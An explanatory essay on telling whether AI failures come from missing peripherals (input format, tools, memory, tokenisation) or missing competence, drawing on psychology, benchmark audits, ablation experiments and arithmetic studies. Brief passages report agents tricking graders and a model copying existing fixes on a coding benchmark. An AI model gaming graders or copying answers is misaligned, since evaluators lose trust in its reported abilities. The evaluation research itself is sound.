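# When an AI system fails a task: missing peripherals or missing cognition

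## What does it mean for a failure to lie outside the thinking?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails a test, it may be unable to do the thinking the test requires. The cause may also lie outside the thinking: input in a form the system cannot read, too little room to work, no memory of earlier steps, a missing tool, or training that never brought the skill out. Both kinds of failure can produce the same score of zero. Psychologists faced this problem with children and animals long before language models existed, and most of the concepts AI researchers now use for it come from psychology and linguistics.

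A student who multiplies 47 by 86 without writing anything down and gets it wrong may never have learned long multiplication, or may know the method but have lost a carried digit. Giving the student pen and paper separates these explanations, because a student who knows the method will now reach 4,042, while one who doesn't will make the mistakes on paper. The pen and paper are a peripheral here, meaning something a person or system needs to show an ability but that is not the ability itself.

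A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has more parts that can cause it to fail than a student with a pencil does. Text reaches the model as tokens, chunks that are often only part of a word or number, so the model does not receive the letters one by one. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, has to convert the image first. The model computes in forward passes, each of which is one run through its layers and produces one token. If a task needs more computation than one pass provides, the model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps are the closest equivalent to the student's sheet of paper.

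Other parts sit outside the model. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the software around the model that composes the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and runs the loop of acting and observing until the task is done. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold its long-term knowledge. It can leave a skill half-finished, so that the model has absorbed the skill from text but does not produce it on request. Philosophers dispute whether a tool or a notebook is a peripheral or part of the cognition, but removing one can make a system fail a task it would otherwise pass.

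### Competence and performance

The standard terms, competence and performance, come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as what speakers know of their language and performance as how they use it in concrete situations. He argued that linguistic theory describes an idealised speaker unaffected by memory limits, distraction and slips of the tongue. His most useful examples are grammatical sentences that listeners still can't follow, such as one that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The grammar assigns this sentence an interpretation just as it does for easier ones, but the listener runs out of memory while keeping track of several unfinished clauses until the verbs arrive. Chomsky reserved the word "acceptable" for sentences that people understand at once, "without paper-and-pencil analysis", so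 his definition already separated what people can understand unaided from what they can work out on paper.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to AI. An English speaker who loses track of a convoluted English sentence is limited in using what they know, whereas their failure to follow Mandarin comes from not knowing the language. Firestone wants researchers to ask which of these a machine's failure resembles before drawing conclusions about its capacities. He calls a comparison "species-fair" when it allows for the constraints on each kind of creature or machine.

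Defining competence as knowledge is awkward for machines because people dispute whether language models know anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the problem by defining competence without referring to knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Conditions are fair when the mechanisms behind the ability can run without obstruction from auxiliary factors, which are causes of failure outside the competence being tested. Fair conditions also rule out success by luck, such as when the right answers happen to be very common tokens.

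This mostly shifts the difficulty rather than removing it. "Fair" means free of auxiliary factors, and a factor is auxiliary only relative to what the test is supposed to measure. Having no paper excuses a failure in a test of multiplication, but not in a test of mental arithmetic. So nobody can call a failure peripheral without first saying which ability is being tested.

Success can also mislead. A student who cheats can succeed without competence, just as an anxious student may fail despite having it. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler case, in which a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, because the tutor kept reusing questions and the student had memorised the answers. Language models could succeed in the same way, since the text they learn from may contain the test. Millière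 and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Psychologists draw conclusions from both success and failure in people, but researchers seem to count only failure in language models. The complaint fits a good deal of sceptical writing but not the whole field, since developers readily present good scores as abilities.

### Infants, mirrors and a chimpanzee

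Babies drop their favourite toys, but this doesn't show that they have no idea unsupported objects fall, because a baby with poor control of its hands would drop things anyway. Psychologists therefore built a test that needs no hands. They staged puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and infants stared measurably longer at the floating one. Firestone takes this to show that they knew about gravity. The longer stares show that the floating object violated the infants' expectations, which is perhaps a little less than knowing about gravity, but is enough to reject the inference from dropped toys to ignorance.

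The mirror test for self-recognition has a similar flaw. An experimenter puts a mark on an animal and watches whether it uses a mirror to find and remove it. An animal that does nothing may have no representation of itself, but Millière and Rathkopf point out that it may also not care about the mark. This possibility doesn't show that any particular animal recognises itself, but it does mean that failing the test isn't enough to conclude that it doesn't.

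Sometimes a failure persists after researchers remove a physical limitation that might explain it. Chimpanzees who grow up around English speakers do not start speaking English, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore had a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, raised in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with the same amount of experience, and he never acquired the syntax that lets signers build complex clauses. Because signing does not require a vocal tract, Firestone argues, it is safer to conclude from this result that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. In 2016, Tecumseh Fitch and colleagues studied the vocal tract directly and found that those of monkeys could produce speech, which shifted the explanation for why monkeys do not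 speak from the throat to the brain.

Firestone describes a machine counterpart to Nim. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, could learn from simple drawings whether two shapes touch or whether one encloses the other. But nine such networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these puzzles, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The usual excuses do not apply, because the drawings were plain and people and networks chose between the same two answers. This is how a failure inside the thinking should look, though Firestone allows that a more accommodating test might still reveal the ability. The result concerns those networks, not AI in general.

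### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

For language models, Millière and Rathkopf sort the auxiliary factors into task demands, limits on computation at test time, and interference between mechanisms.

A task demand is work that a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used two methods to test whether models can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, with pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the first, they put both sentences in a prompt and told the model to answer 1 or 2, running every pair in both orders so that a bias toward "1" would not help. The second method used no question. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so they computed the probability of each sentence and counted a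 success whenever the grammatical one was more probable. The first method requires the model to interpret a question, compare two quoted sentences and give its verdict as a numeral, which are all separate from knowing grammar. Chomsky had made much the same point about people, whose reports on their own competence may be wrong.

The models did worse when asked. Hu and Frank found the same pattern in word prediction and in two kinds of reasoning problem, where they compared writing an answer freely with choosing among options. In one of these problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. A model passes the multiple-choice version if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one, whereas in the written version it has to produce the right answer itself.

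In all these cases, the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training. When scores rise with model size, part of the rise may therefore come from larger models coping better with the test.

Hu and Frank argue that a test with fewer side demands is a purer measure of the ability, not just an easier test. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas putting the same sums in a word problem changes what else the test-taker has to do. Their argument is convincing for grammar, where judging a sentence is a separate task from knowing the grammar. It seems weaker for multiple choice, since picking the right answer out of two takes less ability than finding it. Models also don't always do better on multiple choice. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were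 deliberately hard to reject.

Task demands especially distort comparisons between humans and machines when the two face different ones. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on sentences with one clause inside another, like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". They checked whether the model gave the correct form of each verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Without "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With those three words added, they fell below chance in one condition, where a singular noun stood between two plurals (keys, man, cabinets), giving "hold" a higher probability than "holds" more often than not. People in an earlier Italian study also found the inner verb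 hard but stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fall short at recursive processing, which many linguists regard as the hallmark of human language.

Millière and Rathkopf recount that Andrew Lampinen revisited the comparison in 2024. The human subjects had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the human subjects had faced. A fair experiment gives help to both groups or to neither, because if the examples taught the models the trick, as a sceptic might object, the training may have taught it to the humans too. Lampinen's result doesn't settle how much grammar the small GPT-2 models had, but the earlier gap is no longer evidence of an ability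 that only humans have.

A limit on computation at test time reduces the resources available for the main task without adding another task, like having to do multiplication without paper.

In cases of interference, a system has learned a mechanism that works, but another process gets in its way, much as a bilingual child may stumble in a vocabulary test because the word from the other language comes first. Millière and Rathkopf take their example from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who in 2022 studied a small network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorised answers and then formed a general method for solving such sums, but the memorised answers still lowered its score on new sums until further training removed them.

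Millière and Rathkopf answer the objection that an easily suppressed competence is not much of a competence by replying that researchers can isolate the working mechanism from whatever suppresses it. That reply is good where someone has done so. As van Duijn and colleagues note, such work requires access to a model's weights, which restricts it mostly to small models and narrow tasks. When a large commercial model fails, attributing the failure to interference is usually a guess.

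An auxiliary demand is not always as easy to separate from the ability itself as it is in the grammar test. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models match or surpass average human performance on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet and supplied the new order, the models' scores dropped, and they concluded that the models have no general competence in analogy. Webb's group answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which is trivial for a person who can look at it but hard for a model without tools. Whether keeping track of positions is part of seeing the analogy depends partly on how one defines "analogy", so more scores alone will not settle the question.

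In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) doubts that a bad prompt or a mismatched experiment is quite what linguists meant by a performance failure. He finds a closer analogue inside the network, when several circuits compete to determine the output. He also warns that researchers apply a double standard if they excuse human slips as performance failures but demand near-perfect scores from a model before granting it the same competence.

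### What hangs on the diagnosis

If a model fails because it cannot read its input, training it to reason better is mostly wasted effort, and a new file format might help more. A software update can add a missing peripheral, so an ability can seem to appear overnight in a model whose weights have not changed. By contrast, fixing a missing competence may require a new model, and nobody can say with confidence when that will come.

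The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities. Developers test whether their systems can do things like carry out cyberattacks, and are somewhat reassured when a system fails. That reassurance is justified if the system cannot do the thinking the task requires. But if it failed because the testers wrote a clumsy prompt or left out a tool, a more patient person who intends harm may supply what was missing.

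But blaming the peripherals is also an easy excuse, and an enthusiast can find one for any failure. Grzankowski and colleagues sensibly hold that a failure gives reason to doubt an ability unless another explanation, compatible with the ability, accounts for the failure at least as well. "Something must have got in the way" is too vague to qualify. "The chimpanzee has the wrong throat" did qualify, because it was specific enough for researchers to test by teaching Nim sign language, which needs no throat.

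## How can an experiment show which part is at fault?

Researchers who taught Nim to sign changed only the part they suspected and watched whether the failure went away. The same approach works for an AI agent, a model that acts over many steps through a harness, although an agent has more parts that could be at fault. The test itself could also be at fault, and it makes sense to check it first.

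### Ruling out a broken test

Each task in an agent benchmark usually comes with instructions, a computer environment, a reference solution, and a grader, the program that decides whether the agent succeeded. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sorts benchmark defects by which of these four parts they occur in. Some tasks are impossible. For example, Apple researchers' 2025 test of reasoning models included river-crossing puzzles with no solution. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends treating a score of 0% over many attempts as a warning that the task or grader may be faulty before treating it as evidence about the model.

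Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents do by typing commands into a computer, shows how often that warning is justified. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the production records of its third version and found 125 tasks that no agent had honestly solved. The records also included control runs. Some ran the task author's own solution, which should pass, and some submitted nothing, which should fail. In others, the prompt told an agent to pass by any means, which exposes graders that an agent can trick.

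Only 78 of the 125 tasks survived these checks. Of the other 47, 14 had a reference solution that failed, 8 had failed attempts of which at least half were infrastructure failures, 4 could be passed only by tricking the grader, and 21 had no records establishing that a solution existed. Two tasks show 0% on a leaderboard for different reasons. On one, all 18 attempts crashed before the agent had done any real work. On the other, agents failed 33 times, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens, although the reference solution worked. The count of 78 is generous, because the reference solution had run only once for 53 of those tasks.

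Graders also sometimes mark successful work as failed. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures of agents that operate websites and desktop programs, and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the 150 cases the agent had done what the task asked, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. They sampled only failures, so the study can't show how many recorded successes were wrong.

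Errors in that direction do occur. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from changes to real software projects, are broken. Some have hidden tests that enforce details the instructions never mention, so correct programs fail. Others have tests that check too little, so incomplete programs pass, which may help explain how the best model scored 80.3% despite so many broken tasks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), when it stopped using the older benchmark, but has now withdrawn that recommendation.

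The machine that runs the test can be at fault too. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model and harness on the same Terminal-Bench tasks, varying only the memory and processing power available to each task. Between the strictest setting and the most generous, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

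Fewer crashes explain only part of the rise in success. When the engineers tripled the resource limits, errors fell to 2.1% but the success rate did not change beyond noise, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on their way to a solution. So a crash during a failed attempt may not have caused the failure. When they raised the limits further, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. Agents could now use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages that had not fitted into memory before, so the extra resources were changing what the test measured as well as preventing crashes.

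Terminal-Bench (2026) later repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in the version Anthropic had used. Eight of them needed repair because at least one valid approach could not reliably finish within the limits. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's remedy of running every task with ample resources and then choosing limits that leave the scores unchanged.

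### Strengthening one part

Once the test is sound, the basic experiment is to strengthen one part of the system, hold the rest fixed and rerun the failed tasks. If the system now succeeds at a task, the original failure counts as recoverable, and the success is evidence that the first attempt lacked what the experimenter added.

A failed task can also succeed on a rerun by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on coding tasks and found that a score based on one run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. If a system solves a task half the time, half of its failures on that task will recover on a rerun even if nothing has changed. The experimenter therefore has to rerun the unchanged system as well and count only how many more failures recover with the change than without it.

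Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, ran this kind of experiment on a system that captioned photographs. One component listed words for things in the picture, a second turned the words into candidate captions without access to the picture, and a third picked the best caption. Improving each component would have taken a lot of engineering, so the researchers paid online workers to correct a component's output by hand and fed the corrections back into the system.

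Without corrections, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. On its own, correcting the word lists raised this to 68.0%, removing bad candidate captions raised it to 59.3%, and choosing better among the candidates raised it to 73.6%. All three corrections together raised it to 86.9%. The designers had expected the word detector to be the part most worth improving, but correcting its word lists helped less than choosing better captions.

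Some corrections made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the workers deleted "computer", which the detector had listed by mistake. The second component rated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable, and then produced a caption about a person. So a part may be faulty even if repairing it doesn't improve the result, because a later part may cancel the improvement.

The kind of help also matters. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) gave agents tools that malfunctioned. The help included extra rounds of computation and a short hint about what was wrong with the tools. The hint alone turned most failures into successes, which shows that the tasks were still solvable and that the agents had failed to diagnose the problem. If the test is meant to measure troubleshooting, this result places the fault in the agents' thinking.

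### Removing, replacing, looking inside and reading along

Removing a part is often easier than improving it, but it shows only whether the agent needs that part. If an agent starts to fail when it loses its calculator, it needed the calculator, but this doesn't explain why another agent failed when it had one.

A milder version is to damage a part on purpose. In 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a tool failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool returned an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials that had none. Two fault-free runs agreed in only 63.3% of cases. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate, to 39.9%. An experiment that only removed tools would have missed the agents'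 trouble with wrong values.

Replacing a part with a perfect substitute shows how much the system could gain if that part never erred. The workers in the captioning study were close to perfect substitutes. But a good substitute may also do some of the work of other parts. A person correcting a list of words can see the photograph and has a fair idea of what a caption should mention, so some of the improvement may come from that person's judgment of what matters.

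Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for the missing information inside it. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the input, such as whether a gate in a picture is open, from the numbers the model computes during a forward pass. If the probe succeeds, the information reached the model, and the fault probably lies in a later step. If it fails, the information may have been lost on the way in, or the model may contain it in a form the probe can't detect. A successful probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To find out, researchers have to intervene on that part of the model by altering the numbers and checking whether the answer changes.

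The method that takes the least work is to read the trace, the record of what the agent wrote and did, and judge where it went wrong. But readers often disagree. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), people labelled the causes of failure in 40 agent runs, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI judge agreed with the human labels at 0.84. In the study by Dong and colleagues, two AI judges with the same written instructions disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of the 150 cases.

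Agreement would not guarantee accuracy either, because everyone may overlook the same thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined a public collection of failed runs in which several agents work together. In 26 of the collection's 58 hand-built runs, a content filter crashed the agent that coordinated the others, and the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers mostly blamed a different agent. As Anthropic's experiment shows, the crash need not have caused every one of these failures, but the labels had no category for it.

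A model's written reasoning is also output, and a model, like a person, can give a plausible explanation for an answer it reached in some other way. The reasoning is still a good source of hypotheses about which part failed, and the way to test one is to strengthen that part and rerun the task.

### When two parts are missing at once

An experiment is easiest to interpret when only one part is at fault. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what happens when more than one is. A system attempts 100 tasks under four conditions: unchanged, with readable input, with memory of its earlier steps, and with both.

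| Readable input | Memory | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 |
| yes | no | 30 |
| no | yes | 20 |
| yes | yes | 80 |

If an experimenter supplies readable input first, the score rises from 10 to 30, and they credit readable input with 20 tasks. If another supplies memory first, adding readable input raises the score from 20 to 80, and they credit readable input with 60. Both are correct, because the gain from each part depends on the order. Memory likewise adds 10 tasks if it comes first and 50 if it comes second.

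The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how players in a cooperative game should share their winnings, settles the matter by averaging over the possible orders. Readable input gets (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 and memory gets (10 + 50) / 2 = 30. Together they make 70, exactly the improvement from 10 to 80. For any number of parts n, the credit for part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

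S runs over every set of parts other than i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score with only those parts in place. The last bracket is the change in score when part i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the parts in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Averaging produces a fair-looking number but does not turn two causes into one. Readable input alone recovers 20 tasks, and memory alone recovers 10. If neither kind of help ever spoils a task the system could already do, then at most 30 of the 70 recovered tasks needed just one repair, and at least 40 needed both. For each task that needed both, "it failed because it couldn't read the input" and "it failed because it had no memory" are equally true, so the failure has no single cause.

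Biologists face this problem with genes and environment. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes it as widely accepted that no one can sensibly give either particular credit for a trait in a single case, because their effects are entangled. Across a population, one may still account for more of the variation. A Shapley value likewise applies to a whole set of tasks, and a different mix of tasks would change it.

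The credit a part gets also depends on the weak version it is compared with. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on mistakes. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in every module and tested all 16 combinations of keeping it or replacing it with the model under test. They credited each module with its advantage over the small model, so a stronger starting model would reduce that credit.

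Whether a component helps or hurts can depend on which other components are present. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five harness components on questions that require facts from several documents. With a small Llama model, instructions to reason step by step lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217 when the agent had only tools, but raised it from 0.160 to 0.254 when it also had planning and reflection. Each score comes from a single run on 100 questions, and no single reversal was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the exact pattern may not hold. With the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations Liu tried scored almost the same.

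In Liu's analysis of the small model, tools received 70% of the credit, partly because the tool component also contained the command for submitting an answer. Agents without that component lacked the normal way to submit one. A diagram may show two parts as one, and the arithmetic can't reveal that.

### A maze built to separate the causes

*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiNet v2.0-Gridworld, a test designed for this kind of diagnosis. A vision-language model steers an agent through a maze seen from above. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up or toggle an object, or declare itself done. The prompt lists these actions and states the goal but doesn't explain what any object in the maze is for.

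The researchers can add or remove each mechanism while keeping the drawing style, actions and scoring the same. A key opens a matching door. A switch, drawn as a circle on the floor, opens a gate elsewhere when the agent stands on it and toggles it. Some mechanisms are chained so that the agent must use them in a certain order. For example, a gate's switch may lie behind a locked door. Decoys such as wrong keys and dead ends test whether the agent recovers from a detour. If performance drops when the researchers add a switch and gate and change nothing else, the switch and gate caused the drop.

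To support the comparison, an exact solver searches every combination of position, facing direction, carried items and mechanism states to find the fewest actions needed to reach the goal from any situation. This proves that each maze has a solution, which rules out the most basic kind of broken test. The solver also makes partial credit possible. If the shortest solution takes 40 actions from the start and 30 from the point where the agent stopped, the agent made 25% progress. Opening the right door counts as progress even when the agent is no closer to the goal in a straight line.

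Before the main test, Guruprasad and colleagues tried 12 ways of presenting the task on 15 separate mazes. Three models attempted each maze, giving 45 attempts per condition. In the baseline, which gave the models a picture and a text description of the current state, they solved 27. Without the text description, they solved 5, the fewest in any condition. Explaining how every mechanism works made little difference (25), and extended thinking helped slightly (30). When the models had to write out every action in advance, they solved 11.

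The main test used 50 other mazes and three models, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B. They succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts, 4 by Claude and 1 each by the others. None of the 105 attempts at mazes with a switch and gate succeeded, although in 38 of them the agent stood on a live switch, where one toggle would have opened the gate. Of the models' 132 toggle actions, 15 opened doors, 2 flipped switches and 115 did nothing.

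Guruprasad and colleagues conclude that the models can see, navigate and act well enough, since they opened the doors, but cannot discover by experiment what an unfamiliar object does. A key's use can be guessed because its colour matches the door's, but nothing about a circle on the floor suggests a link to a distant gate.

The length of the mazes doesn't account for the result, although the models solved none that needed more than 45 actions. Among the mazes within that limit, the number of gates explained about 26% of the variation in progress, while the length of the shortest solution explained about 1%.

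Poor vision is a more serious rival explanation. For the main test, the researchers chose the image-only condition, which their sweep had found weakest, because they wanted the models to infer an action's effect by comparing pictures. To learn what a switch does, a model has to notice that a distant gate has changed between frames. If it can't see the change, it will never learn the rule, however good it is at experimenting. Opening doors shows only that the models could see doors and coloured keys. Claude's failed runs also point towards perception, because 91% of its last 30 actions were moves forward into a wall, which has no hidden function to discover.

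In the sweep, explaining the rules did not help the models, as it should have if ignorance of the rules were the main obstacle. But the models also had the text description in that comparison, and may have worked out the rules without the explanation. The published table also pools all 15 mazes, so it doesn't show how many of the solved ones had switches. The natural next experiment would use only mazes with switches and have the same four cells as the invented example, with and without a text description, and with and without an explanation of the switch. If the text description alone were enough for the models to succeed, the fault would lie mostly in seeing. If only the explanation were enough, the researchers' reading would stand.

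Guruprasad and colleagues concede most of this. They write that part of the gap may be perceptual, that their conclusion rests on a single unfamiliar mechanism drawn in one way, and that a text-only version of the mazes would help separate the explanations. They also ran no human baseline. The study establishes that these models fail at switches when given only images, but not whether they fail because they lack a capacity for discovery.

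### Repairs that mislead

Help can turn a failure into a success by giving away the answer. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, examined successful runs of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. Even so, an experiment that added web access and counted recovered failures would have included many cases where the model copied the fix.

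A strong part can also hide a weak one. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026), a harness playing a game with limited shots won half its games without consulting a language model, and explicit planning code raised its win rate by 24 percentage points. In the full system, the harness called the language model on 4.3% of turns, which added 0.005 to an accuracy score that was already above 0.5. The system's overall performance therefore reveals very little about the quality of the model. A better model might not change that performance either, so an experimenter who improved only the model could wrongly conclude that the original was good enough.

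In the invented example, 20 tasks stay unsolved even when the system has readable input and memory. The system may lack the competence for them, or it may lack a third peripheral that nobody thought to supply. The memory may also have been poor, or the grader may be rejecting correct answers. Each failed repair counts against only one explanation, so the case for missing cognition is weak after only two attempts and gets stronger as further specific, plausible repairs fail.

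## Why did language models fail at arithmetic and counting?

Arithmetic is a good task for testing which changes fix a model's failures, because nobody disputes the right answer and researchers can change how a number is written without changing the problem. They have tried changing the input, the tools, the space for writing out intermediate steps, and the training, and each change fixed different failures.

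### Numbers and words as tokens

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Most tokenisers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common strings get their own token, while rare ones stay split into several. As a result, numbers are split haphazardly. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not.

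Many developers have since adopted fixed rules for splitting numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also use tokens of up to three digits, and their tokeniser splits long numbers from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456, 7. Splitting from the right, as people do with thousands separators, gives 1, 234, 567. The difference matters when the model adds another number, such as 9876543.

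| Split | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123 456 7 | 987 654 3 | 111 111 10 |
| From the right | 1 234 567 | 9 876 543 | 11 111 110 |

With the split from the right, each token of the sum depends on the two tokens in the same column and a carry. For example, 567 + 543 makes 1110, so the last token is 110 and 1 carries over. With the split from the left, the last token of the sum contains tens and units, but the last token of each number being added contains only units. The middle token of the sum lines up with parts of two tokens in each number, so the model can't just add token by token.

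Tokens hide letters in a similar way. GPT-4's tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) prints the middle token as "raw", but that would add an extra r. The model receives these three tokens instead of the ten letters a person would see. To add up the r's, it must already have learned that the tokens contain one, none and two.

### Changing only the representation

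Singh and Strouse changed how numbers were split, without changing the model, by adding commas. No token in GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's vocabulary combines digits with a comma, so writing 8,302,080 makes the tokeniser split the number into groups of three digits, counted from the right. They gave the March 2023 versions of both models 90 random additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight worked examples in the same format. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

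Familiarity and extra computation do not seem to explain why commas helped. Numbers with commas are common in ordinary text, but a dollar sign or a # in the same places worked about as well. Commas also add tokens, which give the model more forward passes in which to compute, but neither extra spaces nor separators that preserved the split from the left produced the gain.

The errors were also regular. On a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 did about as well without commas as with them when the sum was as long as one of the numbers added. When a final carry made the sum longer, as in the example above, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Apart from a few malformed answers, every wrong answer in that group had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

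These failures could be corrected without changing the weights, so GPT-3.5 must already have been able to add such numbers when the columns lined up. When the examples showed it how to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the commas were already there.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, changed how a model represents positions. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on addition. They gave each digit a learned signal for its position within its number, and wrote all numbers with the units first so that digits in the same column had the same position. Trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, networks with this signal scored 92.9% on longer problems of up to 100 digits. Adding the input again at every layer and reusing the same layers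 several times raised this to 99.1%.

This supports a weaker conclusion than the comma experiment does. The networks had the position signal throughout training, so their success shows what a transformer can learn when it can tell the columns apart, but not that existing models could already add long numbers and failed only because they misaligned the columns.

Singh and Strouse wrote that the "gold experiment" would train one architecture on the same data with different number tokens, but that it was too expensive for academics. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with small models of 117 million parameters in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. On multiplication, models using tokens of up to three digits gave exact answers 29.0% of the time, and those using single-digit tokens 78.4%. Models using the paper's own encoding,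 BitTokens, which packs an entire number into one token as a row of binary digits, reached 97.8%. On addition, all three scored between 92% and 98%.

Better tokens were not enough by themselves, though. When Kreitner and colleagues stopped ordering the training problems from easy to hard, BitTokens' multiplication score fell from 0.99 to 0.39, below the 0.48 of single-digit tokens. The score is roughly the share of leading digits the model got right.

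Changing the tokens can also change how much computation a model does for an answer. As *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains, a model with three-digit tokens has to produce three digits in one forward pass, while a model with single-digit tokens can produce the later digits in later passes. So part of the advantage of single digits may come from extra computation rather than from clearer input.

Larger models depend less on how numbers are split into tokens, but the split still affects them. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested did worse at addition as the numbers got longer. Many of their errors came from shifting one number by a place or more, and these errors often recurred at regular intervals as length increased, as one would expect if multi-digit tokens were causing them.

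### Counting letters and list items

Tokenisation hides letters from a model without destroying the information about them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the number of r's in each of its tokens, and since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store a count for each token. The proof does not show whether ordinary training teaches a model those counts.

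Singh and Strouse mention a 2023 finding that giving each letter its own token can help models sort words by their second letter. But *CharBench* (2025), a test of character-level tasks on which models averaged 50.3%, notes that earlier studies disagree about how much tokenisation contributes to such failures.

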